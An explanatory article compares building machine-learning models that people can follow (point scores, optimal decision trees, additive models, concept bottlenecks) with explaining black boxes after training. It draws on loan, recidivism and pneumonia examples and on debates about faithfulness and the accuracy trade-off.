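# Building AI systems people can understand versus explaining them after deployment

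## What is the choice between building comprehension in and explaining afterwards?

Machine-learning models help banks decide who gets a loan, courts decide who gets bail, and doctors diagnose and treat patients. People who use a model, check it or are affected by its results often want to know how it arrived at an output. Developers can restrict the model while they are making it so that people can follow how it works, or they can train whatever model predicts best and then use separate tools to explain its behaviour. Researchers have argued for years about which approach is better, and the question is hard to settle partly because the argument mixes up several different choices.

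### One loan decision, two models

A model here is a mathematical function that turns inputs into a prediction. To forecast defaults, a lender starts with records of what it knew about past borrowers when they applied and whether they repaid. The function contains numbers called parameters, and training is an automatic search for the values that bring its predictions as close as possible to those known outcomes. The lender then applies the trained function to new applicants. Because no person chooses the parameter values, a lender can have a model that predicts well without knowing how it does so.

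How hard the model is to follow depends largely on its form. Suppose the lender limits the model to a short points score. Each late payment in the past year adds 2 points, debts above 40% of yearly income add 3, and a credit history shorter than two years adds 1. The lender refuses anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant who has paid late once in the past year, owes $17,000 on an income of $40,000, and opened a first account eighteen months ago gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points and is refused. With simple arithmetic, anyone can check this score and see that the same person would have had 3 points and received the loan with $1,000 less debt.

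Real credit scoring resembles this invented example. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American scoring company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In its technical report, FICO gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

Suppose the lender trains a neural network instead. The network passes several hundred inputs through many layers of arithmetic, with perhaps a million parameters, and estimates the applicant's chance of default at 31%, above the lender's limit of 25%. The lender can print out every parameter, but hardly any of them means anything on its own.

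The neural network is a black-box model, which means people cannot follow how it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model can be a black box because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The network is too complicated, so publishing it would not make it understandable. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it.

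Buying models from third parties adds to the problem. When British regulators surveyed financial firms in 2024, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete understanding. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models. The regulators' 2026 survey found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that firms consider highly important (Wraight, 2026).

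### What the main terms mean

A model is interpretable by design when its makers constrain how the model itself works, before or during training, so that people can follow all of it or some stated part. Rudin describes such models as "constrained in model form", and the constraint can be tight or loose. The points score is tightly constrained, with three inputs and whole numbers. A looser constraint would require only that predicted risk never falls as late payments rise, and would leave the rest of the function as hard to follow as before.

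A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training. For the refused applicant, it might be a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the 31%. It might also be a general statement, such as that people who are behind on current credit are more likely to default on a new loan, or a counterfactual, such as that the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol compare two approaches in the handbook entry *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*. In the post-hoc approach, the developer trains an opaque model as usual, then applies an explanation method to that model and its data. In explanation by design, a single comprehensible model returns the prediction and the explanation together.

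Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds. If the attribution gives debt as the reason for the refusal, but the network's output depended on the applicant's postcode, the applicant might find the reason sensible, pay off $1,000, apply again and be refused again. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge is relying on it. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since an explanation is an approximation and must leave something out.

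Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Testing whether people do better with the explanation than without it cannot show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

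Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from its inputs. In Lipton's strict version, a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. Our points score easily meets this standard. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, may be easy to simulate for one case but hard to simulate as a whole. A tree with 1,024 end points may use only ten questions for any one applicant, so a loan officer could trace a single decision in a minute without understanding the whole tree. For this reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, limits the depth of its standard trees.

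Researchers can also test simulatability on a black box. They show people an input and an explanation, but not the model, and ask them what the model will predict.

### Three choices that the debate runs together

Most of the attention goes to whether to constrain the model or describe it. This is a choice about what kind of model to build, but it is easily mistaken for a choice about timing. "Post-hoc" means after training, which can be before release, since developers may spend months testing a trained model and explanation tools are useful in that period. In their technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) place explanation work at every stage of a system's life, from inception through validation and deployment to retirement. A lender uses a post-hoc method before deployment if it runs attributions on its network during testing, finds that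 the network depends on postcodes and retrains it before launch.

Developers also choose whether to consult the people who are supposed to understand the result. Human-centred design starts from what those people need to know and do, and tests the product with them. Developers can follow or skip this process whether they are building a points score or a neural network. The made-up cases below show how freely the three choices combine.

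| What the lender does | Constrained model? | Before or after release? | With intended users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts fit a points score and hand it to the branches | Yes | Before | No |
| Analysts and loan officers draft the score together and try it on old cases | Yes | Before | Yes |
| A team trains a neural network and works out with applicants, before launch, what a refusal letter should explain | No | Before | Yes |
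| After complaints, a team adds standard feature attributions to a bought-in model | No | After | No |
| After complaints, the lender rewrites its guide to the points score with applicants | Yes | After | Yes |

Distinguishing a model's simplicity from its users' involvement in designing it matters when interpreting the evidence. If loan officers do well with a score they helped to draft, the reason may be the simple model, the drafting, or both. Poor results with a score that head office introduced without notice are weak evidence against simple models.

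### Who needs to understand, and for what

ISO/IEC define explainability in terms of "a given human audience" but don't specify who that audience is. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) tried to fill this gap in *Interpretable to Whom?* by listing six roles that people play around a machine-learning system. One of their worked scenarios is a loan application. For most purposes, the six roles reduce to four kinds of people.

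Developers need to find faults and improve the model, so they want to see its internals as well as its outputs, and they have the training to use both. In the loan scenario, they may work for the lender or for an outside supplier. If they work for a supplier, the lender may see much less of the model than they do.

The professional users here are loan officers and the managers who set lending policy. They have to enter the right information and judge when to override the model, so they need to know what it leaves out. Rudin reports that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, that judges are supposed to account for it themselves, and that many of them may not know this. A loan officer is in the same position when an applicant has just started a better-paid job that is not yet on file.

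The applicant wants to know why the answer was no, and either to challenge the decision or to get a different one next time. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful for a challenge only if it makes claims that could be false and comes with a way to correct the decision if they are. "Your debts exceed 40% of your income" meets the first condition because the applicant can dispute it with bank statements, but "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" gives them nothing specific to dispute.

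Auditors, such as a financial regulator or an ombudsman, have to establish whether past decisions met the rules. According to Tomsett and colleagues, this means a lender must either store each decision with its explanation or be able to regenerate the same explanation later. If the auditor wants to test altered cases, such as one with a different postcode, the system must respond as it would have on the original date. That can take a lot of resources when a model keeps updating itself.

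Past borrowers have an interest too, since the lender trained the model on their records, though they may not know it.

The applicant wants to know how to lower the risk score, while the lender worries about applicants who lower it without becoming safer to lend to. Lipton gives the example of a borrower who improves a debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before. Rudin replies that a score open to this kind of gaming was probably badly designed, and that raising one's credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That seems right as an aim, but it is less help to a lender whose existing score has the flaw.

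### The main positions

Rudin argues that developers should constrain the model wherever the stakes are high. She holds that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the black box. She also suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, restate much of this case and favour building expert knowledge into neural networks during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the case to systems that generate text, arguing that post-hoc methods may succeed but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training does nothing to make a model explainable.

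Others prefer to explain models afterwards, because the most capable ones are opaque and people want to use them. Lipton, who is wary of both camps, grants that post-hoc interpretation does not reduce predictive performance. He also warns that some objections to black boxes would rule out any model that could match or surpass people at complex tasks.

A third view is that neither kind of model is worth much until someone has tested it with the people it is meant for. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin (2026), write that explanations are only valuable if recipients can understand and act on them, and their survey of recent research found that few papers check this. They still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available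 for large language models. The camps therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and much of their disagreement is about how often interpretable models are feasible.

### Is there really a line between the two?

Some researchers doubt that the two approaches are clearly separate. Lipton calls his division between transparency and post-hoc explanation "not absolute", and he denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. Any of them can be harder to understand than a small neural network if it has enough inputs or branches.

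Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that a very large decision tree is transparent, because every question in it is visible, but too large for anyone to read in full. To learn anything useful from it, someone has to process it, for instance by extracting the few rules that led to one applicant's refusal, or by comparing two neighbouring end points to find the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. This work is done after training, often by a separate program, and closely resembles post-hoc explanation. Small trees can also mislead. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment in which people shown a drawing of a tree tended to pick the top question as the most important, which it may not be.

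The same applies to our three-line score, though less severely. If a refusal letter printed the full score, the applicant would still have to work out which line mattered. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for explanation methods, distinguishes what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand, and concludes that even an interpretable model "still needs its relevant result communicated".

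Post-hoc explanations can be exactly right. If a lender's network rejects an application but approves it when rerun with the debt lowered by $1,000, then it is true that owing $1,000 less would have changed the network's decision, even if this reveals little about the rest of the network.

The two approaches can still be distinguished by where an explanation comes from. Sokol and Vogt separate explanations drawn directly from the model's own structure from those that rest on a second, approximating model or on a different representation of the data. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a related test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They count a method as built in if the model computes its output through the method's readable parts, so that changing one of them changes the output. For example, our applicant gets a loan if we change the 3 points for high debt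 to 1, whereas changing a number in a feature attribution leaves the network's answer as it was.

Some models are hard to classify even with this test. They send some information through readable parts and the rest through an unreadable side channel, because they perform worse without it. Gao and colleagues count these models as built in, but concede that their explanations match their computation less closely. A lender using such a model would need to know how much of each decision went through the side channel.

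## How is a model built so that people can follow it?

Developers make a model readable by limiting how many inputs it uses, what numbers it can contain and how the inputs combine. In a loan file or a patient record, every column already has a meaning, so developers keep the calculation short or split it into parts that people can inspect one at a time. A single pixel of a photograph means nothing on its own, so a readable image model first has to turn pixels into something people can name or recognise.

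### Point scores

Experts used their judgement to choose the items and points in many risk scores. CHADS2, from 2001, estimates the risk of stroke. A patient gets 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means 18.2%. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) trace such scores back to a 1928 model of parole violations. They warn that a handmade score may perform much worse than the best score that could be built from the same data.

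Developers who start from data usually fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers. But if four inputs each have a weight of 0.4, rounding removes all four from the model, although together they could have added 1.6 to the total. Rescaling the weights before rounding preserves small ones but can worsen calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome.

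Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches the whole-number scores directly. It looks for the points that minimise

average logistic loss + C × (number of inputs with non-zero points)

and it allows only small whole numbers, such as −5 to 5. The logistic loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to what really happened. If a borrower defaulted and the score had put the chance of that at 80%, the penalty is 0.22. If the score had put it at 10%, the penalty is 2.30. The second part of the formula enforces sparsity, which means using few inputs. With C at 0.01, an extra input has to lower the average penalty by more than 0.01 to earn its place.

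Developers can add restrictions, for instance that a score including the patient's sex must also include high blood pressure or obesity. If the search has time to finish, it ends with a proof that no other score within the restrictions does better on the training data. If that score performs badly, the developer then knows that the restrictions are too tight and that the search did not miss a better one. On six public datasets, Ustun and Rudin compared five-input scores from RiskSLIM with rounded regressions. RiskSLIM had the best calibration on five of the six datasets, and also the best AUC on five. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

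RiskSLIM slows down as the number of inputs grows. *FasterRisk* (2022) uses a quicker, approximate search and returns a collection of good scores to choose from. Hospital staff often act on a category such as "high risk" rather than the total score, so *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment* (2025) sets the points and the category cut-offs together. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) searches for a score that best balances true cases found against false alarms. If a doctor would treat anyone whose risk is above 10%, for example, finding one true case is worth nine false alarms. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) builds the score from decision rules instead of a regression, using boosting, in which each new rule corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

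These methods mostly choose among inputs that someone has already prepared. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) use a language model to propose new ones. Their system, AgentScore, gives the model summary statistics and descriptions of the variables, but no patient records. The model suggests yes-or-no rules, and an ordinary program tests each rule on the data, rejecting those that predict too weakly or overlap too much with rules already accepted. The result is a short checklist in which every item counts for 1 point.

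One AgentScore checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis has four items, and a patient with 2 or more points is classed as high risk. A patient gets one point if a standard measure of lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its five-year best, one if it is at or below 50% of the expected value, another if it is at or below 30%, and one for long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Anyone at 30% or below is therefore classed as high risk on that measurement alone, because they get the points for both 50% and 30%. Across eight hospital prediction tasks, AgentScore had an average AUC of 0.71. The average fell to 0.59 when Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues let the language model write scores without the data checks, so the language model's medical knowledge was not enough by itself.

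### Small decision trees

A decision tree can express that one fact matters only in combination with another, which a simple points score cannot. Suppose borrowers do well when their instalments match their pay schedule, whether weekly or monthly, and often default when the two don't match. A tree can sort these borrowers with two questions, one about how often they are paid and one about how often their instalments are due.

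The standard way of growing trees could easily miss this. Since the 1980s, most programs have been greedy, meaning they pick the question that best separates the cases at the top, then the best question within each branch, and never go back. Here, neither question separates good borrowers from bad ones on its own, so a greedy program would probably start with something else. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, point out that a poor question near the top can require many extra questions lower down, making the tree less accurate and harder to read.

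They search instead for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × (number of leaves)

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and λ is the price of each leaf. With λ at 0.01, a tree with 8 leaves and 12% errors has a value of 0.20. A tree with 9 leaves and 11.5% errors has a value of 0.205, so the smaller tree wins.

Hu and colleagues count about 9 × 10²⁸ possible trees with 20 yes-or-no inputs and a depth of four, too many to try one by one. Their program uses a technique called branch and bound to discard whole groups of trees at once. Suppose the best tree so far has a value of 0.20, and the program is considering a partial tree with 6 leaves. If its finished leaves already get 15% of all cases wrong, its value is at least 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21. Further questions can only add leaves and cannot undo those errors, so the program can discard every tree built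 from this one.

Even so, the exact search becomes very slow with hundreds of inputs. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, a 2025 paper by Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, presents a method that is more than 100 times faster. It searches thoroughly near the top of the tree, where a bad question does a lot of harm, and greedily near the leaves, where it does little. The paper cites earlier findings that greedy trees are on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than the best trees of the same kind, and as much as 10 points less on some datasets. The same shortcut makes it practical to list many trees that are almost equally good.

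### Additive models

Both points scores and small trees are crude with quantities such as age, because they cut them into steps. A generalized additive model gives each input a curve of its own:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, and each f is the curve for one of them. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of yes. The function g converts this probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which the contributions add up. The constant b₀ sets the baseline. The model is a logistic regression if every curve is a straight line, and a points score if every curve is a staircase with whole-number steps.

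For example, a hospital might want to know how likely a patient with pneumonia is to die. Someone looks up the patient's value on each curve, reads off the height and adds the heights together.

| Term | Contribution | Running total (log-odds) | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Age | +0.8 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Low blood pressure | +1.1 | −0.1 | 48% |
| Asthma | −0.5 | −0.6 | 35% |

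The total is −0.6, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^0.6) converts to a risk of about 35%. If the hospital sets the asthma term to zero, the total is −0.1 and the risk is about 48%. Each contribution is added to the total rather than to the percentage, so its effect on the risk depends on the starting risk. For example, the +1.1 for low blood pressure would raise the risk from 12% to 29%, or from 50% to 75%.

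Some inputs matter in combination, so developers can add terms of the form f₁₂(x₁, x₂), each covering a pair of inputs. Each term forms a surface instead of a curve, and people can read it as a coloured map. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) first fitted the single-input curves, then ranked the possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explained. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in their pneumonia data. One of these showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

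The curves can take almost any shape. Caruana and colleagues built theirs from many very small trees. If a tree uses only one input, its output is added to that input's curve. They repeated the training on 100 random samples of the records and drew error bars to show how much the curves varied between samples. They shifted each curve so that its average over the training patients was zero. A height above zero therefore means a higher risk than average, and removing a curve doesn't raise or lower predictions overall.

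To read a curve well, people need to know something about the data behind it. The age curve was flat and low up to 50, crossed zero at about 70 and climbed steeply until the mid-80s. It dipped after 100, which Caruana and colleagues attributed to having very few patients that old. It also jumped at 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance and habits, or by accident. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where the records contained no patients. Hospital staff had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered zero.

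More recent work adds control over the shapes of the curves. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) train a small neural network for each input and each chosen pair of inputs. Penalties and constraints keep the number of terms low, the curves smooth and, where an insurer requires it, always rising or always falling. An actuary can plot the whole curve for a network with a single input, even though nobody can interpret the parameters inside it.

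Additive models become hard to read when they have many terms. Caruana and colleagues also trained one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using almost 4,000 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They sorted the terms by their contribution for one patient and looked at only the top six. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the list began with 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. This explains a single prediction quite well, but someone looking for a dangerous curve would still have thousands to check.

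### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, and on one dataset a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided against using the networks on patients.

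The researchers' worry came from another model they had trained, which produced readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

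The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without that input, but they abandoned the network because they couldn't know what else was wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example that if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

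About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 11% had died. The asthma pattern appeared again, as a curve that dropped when it should have risen. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because these patients, too, got care earlier or got more of it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, reports that the 1990s researchers missed the chest-pain pattern because their rule program produced no rule about it. Training a readable model alongside a black box had therefore revealed only some of the faults.

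The additive model was no less accurate here than a random forest, a black-box method that averages many decision trees. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the random forest's 0.846.

Repairing the model takes more than deleting a term. In the invented example, removing the asthma term puts the patient's risk at 48%, as if asthma were harmless. Doctors believe it is harmful when patients don't get intensive care. If they change the term to +0.5, the risk becomes 60%. They can't use the records to check whether +0.5 is right, because very few asthmatic patients went without the extra care. They have to choose the number using medical judgement, and an additive model at least lets them set it directly.

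Whether a pattern needs repair depends on what the model is for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to asthmatic patients who get the usual care, and those patients do survive more often than other patients.

The case is good evidence that a readable model can expose a fault that accuracy tests miss, since the asthma rule made predictions on those records more accurate. It is weaker evidence that doctors in general would spot such faults, because Caruana and colleagues interpreted the curves themselves, and their paper reports no experiment with other readers and no trial of the repaired model. The asthma fault was also easy to spot because the curve contradicted something every doctor knows. Caruana and colleagues had no such knowledge to check the jump in risk at 67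 against, and they could not say whether it was real.

Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causes, since adding or removing an input can change the others. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) tries to build models that can be read causally. For example, a lender might want to know what would happen if it cut a borrower's credit limit. With an ordinary additive model, it could lower the limit without changing the share of credit in use, although in reality a lower limit raises that share. Zapata Gonzalez first draws a graph of what causes what, then fits a small readable model for each variable using only its direct causes. A change in the limit then changes the share of credit in use, which changes the predicted risk. The answer depends on the graph being correct, and Zapata Gonzalez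 accepts that nobody can fully confirm a graph in practice.

### Concepts and prototypes for images

An additive model with a curve for every pixel would be useless, because the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and the sky in the next. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the task between two models. A neural network first estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour and beak shape. A second, usually much simpler, model then predicts the label from those estimates alone. They tested this on photographs of birds, with 112 concepts, and on knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis such as bone spurs.

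Training needs images that people have marked with the concepts as well as the label, which can be expensive. It uses two losses. The concept loss measures how far the estimated concepts are from the human marks, and the label loss measures how far the final prediction is from the right answer. Developers can train the two parts separately, or train them together on

label loss + λ × concept loss

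where a larger λ makes the network stick more closely to the human meaning of each concept.

Suppose a model decides whether a photograph shows an albatross, and its second part computes the log-odds as −3.0 + 4.0 × (hooked beak) + 2.0 × (black wings). In one photograph, a wave partly hides the beak. The network scores "hooked beak" at 0.2 and "black wings" at 0.9, so the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance of an albatross is 40%. A birdwatcher who can make out the hook changes the 0.2 to 1, which raises the log-odds to 2.8 and the chance to 94%. Anyone who can judge the concepts can correct the model this way, without knowing anything about neural networks. Researchers have since tried to put similar layers into language models.

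The main defect of these models is leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name does not cover. Albatrosses live at sea, so a picture's background helps identify them, but "sea" is not on the list of concepts. If the developer trains both parts together, the network may output 0.95 for a hooked beak over water and 0.65 for an equally hooked beak over land. Both values round to "yes", so the concept loss barely increases. The second part multiplies the difference by 4.0, which changes the log-odds by 1.2. Someone reading the explanation would think the beak had determined the classification, when part of the evidence was the water.

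Leakage also makes it less reliable to correct the model by hand. A birdwatcher who changes 0.65 to 1 means only to confirm the beak, but the second part of the model also uses that number as a sign that the bird is at sea, so the prediction can get worse even though the correction was right.

Training the two parts separately reduces the problem but may not remove it. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) found leakage even when the network had learned the concepts before anyone trained the second part, because its confidence in each concept still reflected other features of the image. Developers can round every concept to yes or no, which leaves much less room for hidden information but lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. Other developers send whatever the list leaves out through a side channel that people can't read.

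Prototype networks compare images with training examples, so they don't need a list of concepts. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network to compare patches of a new image with patches from its training images and add up the similarities. The explanation is a set of picture pairs showing, for example, that this bird's head resembles one from a known species. The sum is part of the model's actual calculation, but the similarities are harder to trust. The network measures them with its own internal numbers, and a person looking at two patches can't tell whether they match in colour, shape or something else. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that ordinary image compression, which people would hardly notice, could change which patches counted as similar.

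### Putting people inside the training loop

Counting inputs, leaves or concepts is a reasonable substitute for asking people whether they can follow a model. Babbar and colleagues cite research in which people found decision trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. But in the same research, people preferred deeper trees when the number of leaves was equal. An older study found doctors who preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

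Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured people's performance and let it decide which model to keep. In statistics, a prior is a preference among models that comes from somewhere other than the data. Developers usually write it as a formula, such as a penalty per leaf. Lage and colleagues looked for the model M with the highest value of

p(X | M) × p(M)

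where p(X | M) is high if the model fits the data X well, and p(M), the prior, is high if people can work out the model's predictions quickly. To measure speed, they showed people a drawing of a decision tree and the details of one case, and timed how long they took to give the tree's answer.

Timing people on hundreds of decision trees would take far too long. For each dataset, Lage and colleagues first trained 500 trees and kept those that passed an accuracy threshold. They then timed people using one tree, estimated from those times how people would do on similar trees, and used the estimates to pick the next tree to test. After ten rounds, they had tested only a small fraction of the candidates and had found a tree that people could follow quickly.

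They ran this with two datasets, one on whether mushrooms are poisonous and one on whether people in a census earn more than $50,000. People answered faster over the rounds. The search ended with the tree that had the fewest questions and shortest paths for mushrooms, and the one with the fewest different inputs for the census. In computer simulations, Lage and colleagues also found that the best tree by one measure of simplicity could rank far down by another. A developer who picks the wrong measure may therefore end up with a tree that scores well on it but is awkward to use.

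The evidence from human participants is thin. Nine people took part in the mushroom experiment and seven in the census one, all of them machine-learning students or postdocs, and the differences were not statistically significant. Practice probably doesn't explain the faster answers, but the evidence for this is one person, who took the same quiz ten times and got only about two seconds faster. In a pilot with paid online workers, average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds for two quite different trees, but times varied too much between workers to show which tree was easier. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full run with such workers would cost about $1,000, and recommended testing the people who will use the model, who are likely to know the task better and be more patient.

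Speed also measures only whether people can trace a model. A doctor could work through a small tree quickly and still accept the asthma rule. Lage and colleagues say developers could replace the timing with another test, such as whether people find errors, which would be better for a hospital.

As a substitute for this kind of judgement, AgentScore uses a second language model to check whether each proposed rule makes clinical sense and reject those that don't. Doctors were involved only at the end, when Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues showed 18 clinicians from six countries four AgentScore checklists next to scores from FasterRisk. In 81% of comparisons, the clinicians said they would rather deploy the AgentScore checklist, and in 71% they thought it would be easier to use at the bedside. They judged the scores on paper, without using them on patients, and were told to assume that both predicted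 equally well.

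## Does a model people can follow predict less well?

Many developers accept black boxes because they expect a readable model to make more mistakes. In a 2016 call for proposals, DARPA, the American military's research agency, illustrated this belief with a chart in which accuracy rises as models become harder to explain. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field by Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), includes a similar chart, though its caption adds that simple models are competitive on simpler problems.

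Rudin calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability, and points out that DARPA's chart of the trade-off had no data behind it and no units on its axes. Her claim is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, because it mainly concerns well-prepared, structured data with meaningful features, such as a loan file. On such data, she writes, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

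### Why a simple model can keep up

Part of every outcome depends on things that are not in the data. A borrower with a good file may lose a job, and one with a poor file may inherit money. Suppose that, without such events, a neural network would get 2% of borrowers wrong and a points score 7%. If chance then reverses the outcome for 30% of borrowers, each model's new error rate is

0.30 + (1 − 2 × 0.30) × old error rate

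which gives 30.8% for the network and 32.8% for the score. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2. On 1,000 test cases, an error rate near 31% is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so the lender may not be able to tell which model is better.

Many other models would land in the same range. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, contains every model that does nearly as well as the best:

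{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the family of models being considered, L(f) is the loss of model f on the data, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the margin. If the best model gets 20% of cases wrong and the margin is 1 percentage point, every model with an error rate of 21% or less is in the set.

A limited amount of data usually allows many accurate models that differ in their predictions. Rudin argues that if this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains some that a simpler model can approximate closely, and the simpler model then belongs to the set as well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Rudin and colleagues, 2023) explains why the set is so often large. A flexible model trained on noisy data fits chance events and does worse on cases held back for testing. When developers notice this, they switch to a simpler family of models,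 in which a larger share are nearly as accurate as the best one.

The argument makes an accurate simple model likely but does not guarantee one, and such a model can be hard to find, as with the optimal scores and trees described earlier. The argument also depends on the benchmark for accuracy. Rudin suggests measuring the margin from the accuracy of boosted trees. If a new kind of model does much better than boosted trees and raises that benchmark, an unchanged points score can fall out of the set.

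### Choosing among equally good models

Two models that are each right about 80% of loan applicants can disagree on as many as 40% of them, because their mistakes may not overlap. One model might therefore approve an applicant the other rejects, and their accuracy figures would give no reason to prefer either model.

Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because it lets experts pick a model for reasons other than accuracy. The fast tree search by Babbar and colleagues can list many near-best trees for one dataset. A hospital could discard every tree that treats asthma as protective, then every tree that needs a test its emergency department can't run, and let doctors choose from the rest.

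Tests of this idea with people are few and indirect. The closest is the timing experiment by Lage and colleagues, which used people's speed to choose among trees that were all accurate enough, but the participants had no special knowledge of mushrooms. The clinicians who judged the AgentScore checklists were experts, but they saw only a few finished models from two methods. Neither experiment measured whether a model that experts picked from a full Rashomon set predicted later cases better.

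### Recidivism and credit

Rudin's best-known example is a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, its rates of correct predictions and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS, the commercial tool, which uses more than 130 factors.

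The comparison weakens the case for paying for COMPAS, but it is little evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Comparisons with machine-learning models are more relevant. Rudin cites two studies that found standard and interpretable methods about equally accurate at predicting recidivism, across many types of crime and definitions of recidivism. Laub and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues that found the same.

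A 2018 credit competition had a similar result. FICO asked entrants to build a black box for predicting default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a recognition prize. She reports that interpretable models and explained black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

Both problems are noisy and have a few strong inputs, such as age and past offences, so the Rashomon argument predicts a tie on them. Rudin also co-wrote two of the three recidivism comparisons with machine-learning models and helped build the winning credit model. Benchmarks run by other people on a wide range of data are a harder test.

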